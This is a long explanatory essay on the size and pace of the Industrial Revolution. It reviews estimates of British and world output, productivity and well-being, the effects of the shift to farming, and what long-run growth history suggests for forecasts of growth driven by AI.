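# How Big the Industrial Revolution Was, and What Long-Run Economic History Implies About Future Growth

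## What the Industrial Revolution was and how growth is measured

The Industrial Revolution was the spread of machine production and coal power in Britain. Historians usually date it from about 1760 to 1830 or 1840. People in rich countries today are more than ten times richer than their ancestors were in 1800. The economic historians Bolt and van Zanden, who work on the Maddison Project's long-run data set, estimate that British output per person rose from $3,306 in 1820 to $37,334 in 2016, at 2011 prices. In the United States it rose from $2,674 to $53,015, nearly twentyfold.

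The largest change in living standards on record began with puzzlingly slow growth as Britain industrialised. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2014), in *Industrialization*, put growth in output per person at 0.4% a year from 1760 to 1800 and 0.3% from 1800 to 1830. At those rates, output per person was only about 28% higher in 1830 than in 1760. At 2% a year, an ordinary rate for a modern rich country, it would have quadrupled.

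### Britain from 1760 to 1840, and the spread abroad

Cotton was the most visible industry. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, Richard Arkwright's water frame and Samuel Crompton's mule let one worker spin as much as many had before. Without these machines, British cotton makers could not have competed with Indian ones under free trade; by 1850, according to Crafts, the county of Lancashire had about 46% of the world's spindles. Iron smelters switched from charcoal to coke, a fuel made by baking coal. Abraham Darby had first used coke in 1709. Coal was very cheap in Britain. In western Britain in the late eighteenth century, heat from coal cost about a fifth as much as heat from charcoal and less than a sixth as much as heat from coal in Antwerp.

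Coal also fueled the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines, and James Watt's improved engines later drove machinery in mills and workshops. Steam spread slowly, and until about 1830 British industry got more of its power from water. Meanwhile, agriculture's share of employment fell from 36.8% in 1759 to 23.5% in 1851, and industry's share rose from 33.9% to 45.6%. Both changes were smaller than is usually assumed, because much of the move out of farming had happened before 1759. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4% of workers, fewer than domestic service and distribution.

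Machine industry had reached continental Europe and the United States by about 1840. Britain made 1.9% of the world's industrial goods in 1750 and 22.9% in 1880. By 1913 its share had fallen to 13.6%, and the United States made 32%. China's share fell from 32.8% to 3.6% between 1750 and 1913. Most of the world's gain in income came after Britain's Industrial Revolution. Bolt and van Zanden estimate that world output per person was $1,174 in 1820 and only $1,225 in 1850. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) estimates that it rose by 1,271%, or nearly fourteenfold, between 1820 and 2020.

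### Total output and output per person

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Statisticians can calculate it by adding up incomes, spending, or what firms produce minus the materials they use. They remove inflation to compare years, and also adjust for price differences to compare countries, since rent or a bus ride costs less in a poor country than in a rich one. The resulting unit is the international dollar. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* defines it as a hypothetical currency that should buy the same quantity and quality of goods anywhere and in any year. Dividing GDP by population gives GDP per person, the usual measure of average income. Gross world product is the GDP of the whole world.

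Much confusion about economic history comes from mixing up total output and output per person. When growth rates are small, total output growth is roughly population growth plus growth in output per person. On Crafts's estimates, Britain's population grew 1.4% a year between 1800 and 1830 and output per person grew 0.3%, so total output grew 1.7%. At those rates, total output would double in 41 years and output per person in 231. The choice of measure can therefore make the Industrial Revolution look fast or slow.

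Growth in total output and growth in output per person differ even more over longer periods. Charles Jones's *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2016) tabulates figures for Western Europe and the United States combined. Between the year 1 and 1820, their total output grew about fourteenfold, but population rose from 19 million to 125 million, and output per person only doubled. Between 1820 and 2006, population grew fivefold and output per person grew twenty-one-fold.

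Incomes can also rise because people die. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, found that English output per person grew faster in the decades after the Black Death than British output per person did in the first half of the nineteenth century. The plague left fewer people to share the same land and tools. Such growth could not last, and Broadberry follows the economist Simon Kuznets in reserving the term "modern economic growth" for rising income together with a rising population.

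### The arithmetic of growth

A quantity growing at a constant annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. A common shortcut, dividing 70 by the percentage rate, works well at low rates but is less accurate at high ones. At 30%, it gives 2.3 years instead of 2.6.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 30 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | about 990 | 1.02 |
| 0.3% | about 231 | 1.09 |
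| 1.02% | about 68 | 1.36 |
| 2% | about 35 | 1.81 |
| 30% | about 2.6 | about 2,600 |

Small differences in the growth rate become large differences in income if they last. Two centuries of growth at 1.2% a year multiply income by about 11, while two centuries at 2% multiply it by more than 50. But people living through a change in the growth rate could easily miss it, because the effect is small over short periods. After a decade, an economy growing at 1.02% a year is only about 10% ahead of one that started at the same size and grew at 0.07%, even though its growth rate is nearly fifteen times higher.

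On a chart with an ordinary axis, anything that grows at a steady 2% for long enough looks flat and then seems to shoot upwards, even though the rate never changed. Economists often use a logarithmic axis instead, on which equal distances stand for equal percentage changes, so steady growth appears as a straight line and a real acceleration appears as a bend.

Errors in the data also matter more for growth rates than for levels. No country's official statistics fully cover GDP before 1900, so historians estimate it from sources such as tax records, wages and farm accounts. Bolt and van Zanden grade even the Western European figures for 1820 third on a four-step scale of quality. If British income in 1820 was really 30% higher than they estimate, the rise to 2016 would be nearly ninefold instead of elevenfold, which is still huge. But a 30% error at one end of the period from 1760 to 1830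 would shift the growth rate by almost 0.4 percentage points a year, about as much as the entire growth rate that Crafts found.

### Productivity and the Malthusian economy

Output per person can rise because workers have more machines or land to work with, or because they get more out of what they have. To capture the latter, economists use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour, capital and land. They work out its growth as a leftover:

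growth of output = *a* × growth of capital + *b* × growth of labour + *c* × growth of land + growth of TFP

Each input's weight is its share of production costs. For example, an economy might have weights of 0.2 for capital, 0.6 for labour and 0.2 for land. If capital grows 2% a year, labour 1% and land not at all, the inputs account for 1% annual growth in output. If output grows 1.5%, TFP growth is the remaining 0.5%. Economists often read this number as the pace of technical progress, but it also includes any error in measuring the inputs. Moses Abramovitz, an early user of the method, called it "some sort of measure of our ignorance".

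Life before industrialisation was so different because of the land term. In a Malthusian economy (named after the English economist Thomas Malthus), higher incomes lead to more surviving children, the larger population has to share the same land, and wages fall back to where they were. According to the economist Jón Steinsson, England's population fell between 1300 and 1450 and real wages rose. Population then recovered up to 1600 and wages fell, and by 1630 both were roughly where they had been in 1300. Better technology in such an economy mostly increases the population. Brad DeLong, writing for Equitable Growth, reckons this was the normal condition for 95% of the time since the invention of agriculture.

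The formula shows roughly how much population growth held back incomes. If land has a weight of 0.2, the weight Broadberry uses for most of the period before the 1830s, and population grows 1.4% a year on a fixed area, then the shrinking amount of land per person takes nearly 0.3 percentage points a year off growth in income per person. Productivity growth has to make that up before income per person can rise. Crafts estimated British TFP growth at 0.4% a year between 1800 and 1830, so most of it only offset the loss of land per person. A century earlier, according to Crafts, population growth above about 0.5% a year had been enough to push real wages down significantly. Growth of 0.3% per person was slow, but it looks more impressive against that background.

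### Growth at the frontier

Frontier growth is growth in the countries that already use the best technology. Catch-up growth happens in poorer countries, which can copy methods developed elsewhere, and it can be much faster. By Bolt and van Zanden's figures, Japanese output per person was a fifth of the American level in 1950 and grew more than 8% a year over the next twenty years, while American output per person grew about 2.3% a year. Catching up is not guaranteed, and countries can also lose ground. Argentina was one of the richest countries in the world around 1900 and has since fallen well behind. Britain had the highest output per person of any country Bolt and van Zanden list for 1820, so its early growth counts as frontier growth, like America's.

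Output per person in the United States has grown remarkably steadily, at about 2% a year for 150 years. In his essay *Macrohistory in Six Facts* (November 2026), the economist Basil Halperin calls this the most important fact in modern macroeconomics. The Great Depression reduced output temporarily, and the arrival of running water, electricity, cars, computers and the web did not change the long-run growth rate much. Jones puts output per person at around $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, at 2009 prices. A later version of his chart, reproduced in the Conversable Economist blog post *The remarkable steadiness of US economic growth* (2023), shows the same straight line on a logarithmic axis.

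This "steady" growth has varied somewhat. Jones's averages are 1.76% a year for 1870 to 1929 and 2.23% for 1929 to 2007, which imply doubling times of about 40 and 31 years. Some early industrialisers also grew more slowly than 2% a year. In the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives around 1.5% a year for Britain and Sweden over the past 200 years, and Bolt and van Zanden's figures imply about 1.2% for Britain between 1820 and 2016.

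Halperin summarizes growth per person as rising from 0.01% a year to 0.1% around 1750, then to 1% around 1870, and finally to the modern 2%. These figures are best read as orders of magnitude, since Crafts estimates that Britain was already growing at 0.9% a year between 1830 and 1860.

Halperin also charts how long world GDP takes to double. On his figures, this has fallen from 100,000 years in the distant past to about 35 years now. But 35 years is how long American income *per person* takes to double at 2% a year. Total world output has recently doubled faster than that, because population was growing as well. World output per person rose about 2.2% a year between 1950 and 2000, according to Bolt and van Zanden, and DeLong, in *The Reality of Economic Growth*, puts population growth at 1.9% a year in the first half of that period and 1.6% in the second. Together that makes about 4% a year,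 or a doubling roughly every 18 years.

### Size, speed and the comparison with AI

We need historical evidence on both how much living standards changed and how fast, because these are separate questions. Sustained slow growth can produce an enormous change, while a short burst of fast growth can leave living standards little changed.

People who think about advanced AI care about both, because the Industrial Revolution is the clearest case on record of technology raising the growth rate itself. Some ask whether AI could bring explosive growth, which in this literature means gross world product growing by more than 30% a year and so doubling in under three years. The forum post *Explosive growth from substitution* begins with the rapid rise in revenue from AI data centres. It argues that current growth is very weak evidence of how long such growth can continue, so it makes more sense to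 study an episode that has already played out. The research group AI Impacts also treats the nature of the Industrial Revolution as relevant to AI forecasting, but in *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* its researchers list evidence and say they have no considered view. Others are more interested in who gained. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) discusses what automation might do to pay, drawing on the early industrial decades, when output per worker rose and real wages stagnated.

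According to Halperin, what we should expect of future growth depends on which part of the past we extrapolate from. Based on the last 150 years in the United States, we should expect American income per person to double by about 2060. But if we use the much longer record of world output, in which doublings have come closer and closer together, we have reason to expect growth to speed up again.

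## Measures of health, wealth and power over three thousand years

Income per person leaves out how long people live, how they are governed and how much physical power they can use. Luke Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (2017) attempts to measure changes in all of these over three thousand years. Muehlhauser began the study as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and finished it as a personal project. He wanted to know how much human well-being differed before and after industrialisation, whether anything else in recorded history had changed it as much, and how deadly a catastrophe would have to be to undo the gains.

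He first listed what he thought mattered to people, then looked for a measure of each that reached back to 1000 BCE. He found no usable measure of happiness or of social life, such as trust and friendship. For the rest, he chose six measures.

| Aspect of well-being | Measure | Source of the line before about 1800 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health | Life expectancy at birth | A gently rising line between 25 and 30 years, based on historians' general view |
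| Economic well-being | World GDP per person | The economist Brad DeLong's estimates |
| Economic well-being | Share of people in extreme poverty | A gently sloping line back from 1820, when estimates begin |
| Energy | Kilocalories per person per day | The historian Ian Morris's estimates for leading regions |
| Technology | War-making capacity | Morris's scores for the same regions |
| Political freedom | Share of people living in democracies | Zero, because the ratings he used begin in 1800 |

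Extreme poverty here means living on less than a dollar a day, adjusted for local prices. Muehlhauser included war-making capacity among the measures of well-being as a stand-in for technology in general. A country that can fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly people there, and records of warfare are unusually good.

All six lines look almost flat until about 1800 and then improve sharply. World life expectancy had varied by perhaps 5 years before industrialisation, and by 2000 it was about 36 years higher. For comparison, Muehlhauser cites an estimate that curing all cancers would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States. He expected AI systems capable of automating most human labour to matter vastly more than such a cure.

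### World income before anyone measured it

The income line comes from DeLong's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998). It puts annual world output per person, in 1990 international dollars, at roughly $90 to $200 from ancient times to 1800, then $300 in 1850, $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000.

Nobody has direct figures for world output before 1800, so DeLong inferred it. He compared existing estimates of income per person from 1820 onwards with the growth rate of world population. Until the Second World War the two moved closely together, as a Malthusian would expect, and each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. DeLong then used this relationship to estimate early incomes from estimates of early population growth. His income series falls from $133 in the year 1000 to $89 in 1300 because population growth slowed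 in his source, and he had no separate evidence that incomes fell.

The population figures are shaky too. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, reviewed the main data sets and found that most were educated guesses, usually adjusted from other people's earlier ones. One widely used 1978 book, which DeLong's population source relies on heavily, estimated the number of people alive before 10,000 BCE partly from how densely gorillas live today. When DeLong reprinted the paper for Equitable Growth in 2014, he wrote of his own method that "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air" by reasoning from slow population growth.

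Part of the rise after 1800 also comes from an assumption. Standard estimates value past output at recent prices, without adjusting for the many modern goods that were unavailable in 1800 at any price. DeLong estimated that about three quarters of today's spending is on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. In some growth models, real output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of different goods, so he multiplied the growth since 1800 by another factor of four. He called this step somewhat arbitrary and also published the series without it. In that version, income rises from $722 in 1800 to $6,103 in 2000, about eightfold instead of 34-fold. Newberry considers the unadjusted series more accurate, but Muehlhauser charted the adjusted one.

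There is a case for some adjustment. In a lecture, *How Much Wealthier Are We Today þan Our Counterparts of the Past* (2022), DeLong gives the example of Nathan Rothschild, the richest private citizen of the early nineteenth century, who died in his fifties of an infected abscess and would have given nearly his whole fortune for a course of antibiotics. But no one knows whether four is the right number, so the eightfold figure is safer to quote. DeLong's newer guesses, which make no allowance for new goods, are similar: $1,100 a year in 1770 and $11,600 in 2010, in more recent dollars.

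### Energy and war

Morris built the numbers in *Social Development* (2010) to explain why the West came to dominate the world, which required comparing East and West over 16,000 years. He defines social development as a group's ability to master its surroundings and get things done. He scored it on energy, city size, war-making and information technology, giving 250 points on each to the leading society of the year 2000. Muehlhauser borrowed the energy estimates and the war-making scores for a different purpose.

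At each date Morris looked only at the most developed area, or "core", of the West and of the East, so neither measure is a world average. The Western core starts in southwest Asia, expands to Egypt and then the Roman Mediterranean, moves to northwest Europe by 1700 and reaches the United States by 2000. The Eastern core stays in the Yellow and Yangzi river valleys until the nineteenth century and includes Japan by 1900. Muehlhauser guessed that the curve for average world energy use would bend somewhat less sharply, since people outside the cores presumably use less energy.

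The energy figure is the sum of food, animal feed, fuel and raw materials. Morris started from a 1971 magazine diagram by the geoscientist Earl Cook, who gave rough totals for six types of society but cited no sources. Morris treated the totals as orders of magnitude and adjusted them with whatever evidence he could find, including fuel statistics, wages, crop yields and traces of ancient pollution. He worked back from 2000 to 1700, then estimated figures for the Roman world and for the hunter-gatherers of 14,000 BCE, and filled in the gaps last.

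To measure war-making capacity, he estimated how many fighters a society could field, then adjusted for their weapons, speed, defences and supplies. He modelled this on the way wargamers quantify armies. An American M16 can fire at least 700 rounds a minute, compared with 20 to 30 for a standard British rifle of 1900. After weighing many such comparisons, he judged the United States of 2000 to be 50 times as militarily powerful as the Western powers of 1900. He called the ratio a "guesstimate" and thought 100 just as plausible.

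| Year | Energy, Western core (kcal per person per day) | War-making, Western core (points) | World income with new goods ($) | World income without ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 BCE | 20,000 | 0.03 | 127 | 471 |
| 1 CE | 31,000 | 0.12 | 109 | 404 |
| 1000 | 26,000 | 0.06 | 133 | 494 |
| 1500 | 27,000 | 0.13 | 138 | 512 |
| 1800 | 38,000 | 0.50 | 195 | 722 |
| 1900 | 92,000 | 5 | 679 | 1,263 |
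| 2000 | 230,000 | 250 | 6,539 | 6,103 |

### How much of the bend is real

Muehlhauser drew his charts with linear axes. Energy use in the Western core rose more than ninefold between 14,000 BCE and 1800 and only sixfold since, but the earlier rise is barely visible on a linear chart. On a logarithmic scale, the curves still turn upward around 1800 because growth rates rose. On Morris's figures, energy use per person grew about 0.02% a year from 1000 BCE to 1800 and about 0.9% a year over the next two centuries. Income growth, without the new-goods adjustment, rose from about 0.015% a year to about 1.1%.

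The date of the bend is less clear. War-making capacity nearly quadrupled between 1500 and 1800 as guns improved and armies grew, but its biggest jump came in the twentieth century. World life expectancy more than doubled after 1900, so most of the 36-year gain must have come then too.

DeLong now puts the great break in technology at 1870. In *The False Calm Before Steam*, he measures technology as average income multiplied by the square root of population, on the reasoning that supporting more people from the same resources takes better methods. By this index, technology improved nearly fivefold between 1000 BCE and 1770. Almost all of this improvement went into feeding more people, so average income hardly moved. The index then grew 0.33% a year until 1870 and at least 2.1% a year afterwards. DeLong does not insist on the square root, and a different power would change these rates, but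 it would not change his basic point that flat average income before 1800 is compatible with a good deal of progress.

A more serious problem is that the six lines are not independent evidence. Muehlhauser based the pre-1800 parts of three lines largely on assumption, and the income line is population growth converted into dollars. The measures also overlap, since extreme poverty falls when incomes rise and Morris himself treats war-making capacity as a function of energy use. The simultaneous turn in all six lines is therefore less remarkable than it looks.

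The size of the change in life expectancy is much harder to doubt. Every regional estimate Muehlhauser found for ancient or medieval times was below 45 years, and many were far below it. One source gives 22 to 35 for ancient China, and another gives 20 to 35 for Europe before the late eighteenth century. The world average was approaching 70 when he wrote, so the early estimates could be off by a lot without closing the gap.

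Political freedom, which he couldn't measure, might follow a different pattern. He thought the best measure would be the share of people who are not enslaved, but he gave up after spending some time trying to estimate it. Slavery had largely died out in northern Europe by the late Middle Ages, but it flourished in the Islamic world. According to the historian Seymour Drescher, whom he quotes, slavery within Africa reached its greatest extent only in the 1850s and 1860s. A chart of slavery might therefore show some of its worst years well after Britain industrialised.

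Happiness is even harder to estimate. People living today in conditions like those before industrialisation report much lower well-being than most, but people adapt to their circumstances, and perhaps our ancestors had too. Morris warned that we cannot infer from his scores whether people were happier.

Muehlhauser assumed for convenience that the Industrial Revolution was the main cause of all six bends. He found this plausible but was unsure whether to call it probable. The case is strongest for energy, where fossil fuels account for about 63% of the increase in the Western core between 1800 and 1900. It is weaker for democracy, which might have spread for separate political reasons. Most of the lines turn decades after British industry took off. He suggests this is because machine industry took time to spread abroad, and even in Britain it took several decades to do much for ordinary people's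 well-being.

### What a catastrophe could undo

Gains this recent might not be permanent. Muehlhauser looked for past reversals among the deadliest events in recorded history, counting only those that lasted three decades or less. He estimates that the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's people between 1345 and 1353, and that Genghis Khan's conquests killed 9.5%. Since industrialisation, the First World War and the 1918 influenza have been the deadliest, together killing about 4.1%. The Second World War killed 2.9%.

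He found no lasting effect from any of these on his six measures, or even on world population. This is weak evidence about the medieval disasters, because he drew several of the early lines smooth. He adds that populations usually recovered within a few decades, but according to Steinsson, England's population did not recover until about 1600. Still, a lasting worldwide collapse as large as the later gains would probably have left some trace in the historical record.

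Muehlhauser would start to worry seriously about a reversal of the gains if more than 15% of the world's population died, or about 1.1 billion people when he wrote. He started from the 4.1% loss that the industrial world had survived, multiplied it by four, "somewhat arbitrarily", and rounded down. He didn't use the medieval cases because they might not help much. A Malthusian economy tends to return to where it was after a plague, and nobody knows whether an industrial one would.

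This is a rough guess, as his own ranges show. For the Black Death, he averaged a low estimate of 21 million deaths and a high one of 68 million, or roughly 5% and 18% of the world's population. If the high estimate is right, humanity has already survived a loss bigger than his threshold. For the 1918 influenza, he assumed 60 million deaths, but the toll could be as high as 100 million according to the main study he used. With that figure, his rule would give a threshold of about 25%. He also notes that deaths might be the wrong measure, since a global dictatorship could reverse the gains while killing far fewer people.

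### Farming, the only rival

Muehlhauser considers the adoption of farming the best candidate for a change comparable in size to the Industrial Revolution, but says little about it because it came before written records. Farming began in the Near East around 10,000 BCE and greatly increased the number of people. On the estimates DeLong used, world population grew from about 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in the year 1. Newberry cites genetic evidence suggesting that farming populations grew five times as fast as earlier expanding groups of hunter-gatherers.

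People's bodies often got smaller after farming arrived. A systematic review cited in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* found declining height in 14 analyses from Europe, Africa, Asia, the Middle East and the Americas. The fall was especially large in South Asia, at about 9 centimetres for men, according to *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians*. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examined 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found stunted growth after farming arrived, followed by about 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

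Not every region fits this pattern. In some places height held steady or even rose, and *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* describes a "mosaic" of local outcomes. DeLong, writing for Equitable Growth, puts men's average height at 69 inches before farming and 63 inches after it. That six-inch fall, about 15 centimetres, is much larger than the one in South Asia, so it is probably too big for a world average. The blogger and grant-maker Holden Karnofsky also gives a lower figure for early foragers. In *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, he puts their men at 5'3" to 5'6", much the same as later European farmers.

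Farming increased the population without making people more comfortable. *Population Genetics and Signatures of Selection in Early Neolithic European Farmers* explains that settled life and stored food let mothers wean their babies earlier and have the next one sooner. In a Malthusian economy, the extra food then went to feeding the additional people. Diets narrowed, a failed harvest could cause famine, and infections spread more easily in crowded settlements full of animals.

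DeLong supports this with a calculation. A population with plenty of food can grow about 2.5% a year, as European settlers in the Americas did, but world population grew only 0.07% a year between 5000 BCE and 1345 CE. He concludes that most people had barely enough to live on. His 2022 lecture puts average income at $1,200 a year before farming and $900 in the agrarian age, a quarter less. These numbers are inferred from skeletons, and infection stunts children's growth, as hunger does. If disease caused much of the stunting, early farmers were sicker than foragers but not necessarily that much poorer.

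Other, weaker evidence also suggests that life got worse. Karnofsky argues that settled societies had more hierarchy and slavery than nomadic ones, and perhaps twice the rate of violent death. But some foragers were settled too, and those on the northwest coast of North America kept slaves. He guesses that anywhere from half to all of humanity was nomadic before farming, so the size of the shift is uncertain. Data on life expectancy could even reverse his conclusion. Hunter-gatherers studied in modern times live about 35 years on average, roughly as long as Swedes did in the eighteenth century, but ancient skeletons suggest an average closer to 20. If the lower figure is right, health may have been slowly improving all along.

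Farming was plainly a gain on Morris's measure. Energy per person in the Western core more than doubled between 9000 and 3000 BCE, from 5,500 to 12,000 kilocalories a day. People can eat only so much of that energy, and farming societies generally had more substantial houses and more possessions than foragers. So early farmers may well have owned more but been less healthy.

Industrialisation raised both population and income. On DeLong's figures, world population grew sevenfold between 1800 and 2000, yet income per person rose more than eightfold, even without counting new goods.

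## Reconstructed output and productivity in Britain and the world

Enough records survive from as early as the thirteenth century for historians to estimate what people in Britain produced, which is much better than inferring early incomes from population growth, as DeLong did for the world. *British economic growth, 1270–1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2015) uses these records to reconstruct six centuries of national accounts, and the Bank of England's long-run data set now includes its figures.

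### From farm accounts to GDP

The method is to estimate the output of farming, industry and services separately and then combine the estimates. *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2010), the working paper that preceded the book, explains the steps and gives preliminary figures.

Multiplying the acres under each crop by the bushels per acre gives crop output. Medieval yields come from manorial accounts, the records that officials kept of a lord's own farmland. For about 1550 to 1750, yields come from probate inventories, which list and value what farmers owned when they died, and after that from farmers' account books. England had about 2.43 million acres of wheat around 1300. Each acre yielded about 8 bushels after setting aside seed for the next year, so the harvest was about 19.4 million bushels. The yield rose to 14 bushels by 1700 and 28 by the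 1860s. Livestock output takes more guesswork, because the number of animals, the share that farmers milked or slaughtered each year and the yield per animal all have to be estimated. The estimates value all output at 1700 prices, so the total changes only when quantities do.

The evidence for industry is patchier. Customs records give exports of raw wool, and subtracting these from English wool production gives a rough measure of cloth-making. The team uses coal shipments from north-eastern ports as a proxy for coal mining, and the number of new English titles as a proxy for printing. For building, it assumes growth in line with population, then adjusts for the growth of towns and the construction of cathedrals and abbeys.

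Service output is even harder to estimate. Inflation-adjusted tax revenue is the measure of government output before 1700. Housing and domestic service are assumed to grow with the population, which rules out any productivity growth among servants. Finally, each sector is weighted by its share of the value produced. In 1700 the shares were 28% for farming, 38% for industry and 34% for services.

### How the estimates of British growth came down

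Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published pioneering estimates of British growth in 1962. For the early nineteenth century, they divided total money incomes in certain years by a price index. This is risky when prices are changing a lot, as they were during and after the wars with France, because any error in the index carries over into the growth estimate. If money incomes rise 20% over thirty years while the index falls 30%, real income appears to grow 1.8% a year. If prices really fell only 15%, the true rate is 1.15%.

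Nicholas Crafts showed in 1985 that Deane and Cole had overstated growth by using an unsuitable index. Their figures implied that output grew 2.7% a year between 1801 and 1831. Crafts cut this estimate to 2.0%, and he and Knick Harley lowered it to 1.9% in 1992. With the 2015 data, the estimate is 1.6%.

Harley had meanwhile found a separate problem in the standard index of industrial output, which Walther Hoffmann had published in 1955. Hoffmann had data for only 56% of industry. To cover the rest, he scaled up the weights of the industries he had in proportion. This nearly doubled the weights of cotton and iron, which were growing much faster than almost every other industry.

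An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose cotton and iron make up 10% of industrial output and grow 6% a year, while other industries grow 1.5%. Industry as a whole grows 0.10 × 6 + 0.90 × 1.5 = 1.95% a year. Hoffmann's method raises the 10% weight to 10/56, or about 18%, so industry seems to grow 2.3% a year. Harley and Crafts fixed this by increasing only the weights of the other industries.

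The same example shows how rapid change in a few industries can have little effect on GDP. Industry was about a third of the British economy in 1801, so cotton and iron would be about 3% of GDP. Growing at 6% a year, they would add only 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth. But after thirty years at these rates, they would make up 29% of industrial output at the original prices, and industrial growth would have risen from 1.95% to 2.8% without any industry speeding up. In reality, cotton got cheaper, so its share of spending rose less. In Broadberry and colleagues' preliminary figures, industrial growth rises in steps, from 1.0% a year in 1760–1780 to 2.2% by the end of the century, 2.6% in 1801–1830 and 3.0% after that.

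Antràs and Voth (2000) recount several criticisms of these estimates in *Productivity Growth During the English Industrial Revolution*. Julian Hoppit argued that the evidence for the weights is fragile. R. V. Jackson reworked the industrial data and found that growth sped up in the 1780s, earlier than Crafts and Harley had thought. They accepted his series as a possible alternative. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected that national averages leave out much of what was revolutionary, such as regional specialisation and changes in the work of women and children. They may well be right, but this doesn't imply that average output grew faster than estimated.

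Peter Temin's objection is more serious. If only cotton, iron and a few other industries were improving, Britain should have specialised in those and imported most other manufactured goods. But it kept exporting most of them, so Temin concluded that progress must have been widespread. Crafts and Harley replied with a more flexible model of trade, in which Britain could export these goods even though progress was concentrated in a few industries. Their reply shows that the trade data are compatible with slow growth, but not that they are evidence for it.

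### What was left after counting capital and labour

Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, calculated TFP growth from the new data, counting only capital and labour as inputs and measuring labour in hours worked. Between 1800 and 1830, output grew 1.62% a year, capital 1.59% and hours 1.33%, and he gave capital a weight of 0.4 and labour 0.6. So TFP growth was:

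1.62 − 0.4 × 1.59 − 0.6 × 1.33 = 0.19% a year

In 1981 Charles Feinstein used Deane and Cole's output figures to estimate productivity growth of 1.3%. Growth in inputs accounted for 1.4 percentage points of his output growth, almost the same as in the new calculation, so nearly all of the difference between the two productivity estimates comes from slower output growth in the new one.

| Estimate (% a year) | Output, 1760–1800 | TFP, 1760–1800 | Output, 1801–1830 | TFP, 1801–1830 |
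|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein (1981) | 1.1 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Crafts (1985) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Crafts and Harley (1992) | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.35 |
| Crafts (2019) | 1.2 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 0.19 |

(The 2019 figures for 1760–1800 are averages of two twenty-year periods.)

The choice of weights hardly matters for these decades, because capital and labour grew at similar rates. Leaving out land matters more, because farmland grew slowly and ignoring it overstates the growth of inputs and understates TFP growth. If we add land to the 2019 figures, using the weights and land growth from Crafts's 1985 work, TFP growth is about 0.34%, close to the 0.4% in his 2014 survey. The 0.19% estimate is therefore imprecise, but both it and the 0.34% figure are far below 1.3%.

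Crafts's estimates for later periods put these decades in perspective:

| Period | Output (% a year) | Output per hour | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1780 | 0.85 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1780–1800 | 1.48 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.62 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 1830–1856 | 2.36 | 1.11 | 0.46 |
| 1856–1873 | 2.38 | 2.06 | 1.34 |
| 1873–1913 | 1.86 | 1.06 | 0.68 |
| 1950–1973 | 3.36 | 3.74 | 2.44 |
| 2007–2016 | 0.95 | 0.07 | −0.29 |

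Output per hour in Britain grew more than three times as fast in the late Victorian decades as it did between 1800 and 1830, although the later period is often described as one of British failure. Steam power had added almost nothing to productivity by 1830. In *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (2021), Crafts concludes that growth accelerated gradually, without a sudden "take-off".

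The peak after 1856 is less certain than it looks in the table. It depends on estimates that total hours grew only 0.32% a year, and Crafts regards historical figures for hours as unreliable. Broadberry and de Pleijt (2021), in *Capital and Economic Growth in Britain, 1270-1870*, counted people instead of hours, and their preliminary estimate of TFP growth from the 1830s to the 1860s is only 0.43% a year. There is also an alternative set of hours estimates in which people worked much longer by 1800 than in 1760. If those are right, output per hour fell in the late eighteenth century, and part of the growth in income per person came from people working more.

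Broadberry and de Pleijt also tested the economist Walt Rostow's idea of a take-off. Rostow had argued that investment must jump from about 5% of national income to 10% or more within about two decades, and he dated Britain's jump to the years after 1783. They estimate that domestic investment rose from 4.8% of GDP in the 1780s to 7.0% in the 1790s, but was back at 4.9% in the 1820s. It did not reach 10% until the 1840s.

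### A check from wages, rents and interest rates

All the estimates above depend on figures for how much Britain produced. Antràs and Voth found a way to estimate productivity growth without them. Everything a country earns goes to someone as wages, profits or rent. If output grows faster than inputs do, then each hour of labour, acre of land and unit of capital must on average be earning more. So TFP growth should equal the growth in real payments to each input, weighted by its share of income:

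growth of TFP = 0.5 × growth of wages + 0.35 × growth of returns to capital + 0.15 × growth of land rents

Wages came from Feinstein's series, which covers occupations employing four out of five Britons in 1851. Rents came from records of charity-owned land. The return to capital was the hardest to measure, and was estimated from the yield on government bonds, the price of capital goods and their rate of depreciation.

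Between 1801 and 1831, real wages grew 0.34% a year, returns to capital 0.83% and rents 0.20%, which together imply total factor productivity (TFP) growth of 0.49% a year. The same calculation gives 0.12% for 1770 to 1801 and 0.56% for 1831 to 1860. Crafts and Harley's output figures, with land included, give similar rates of 0.19% for the late eighteenth century and 0.50% for 1801 to 1831.

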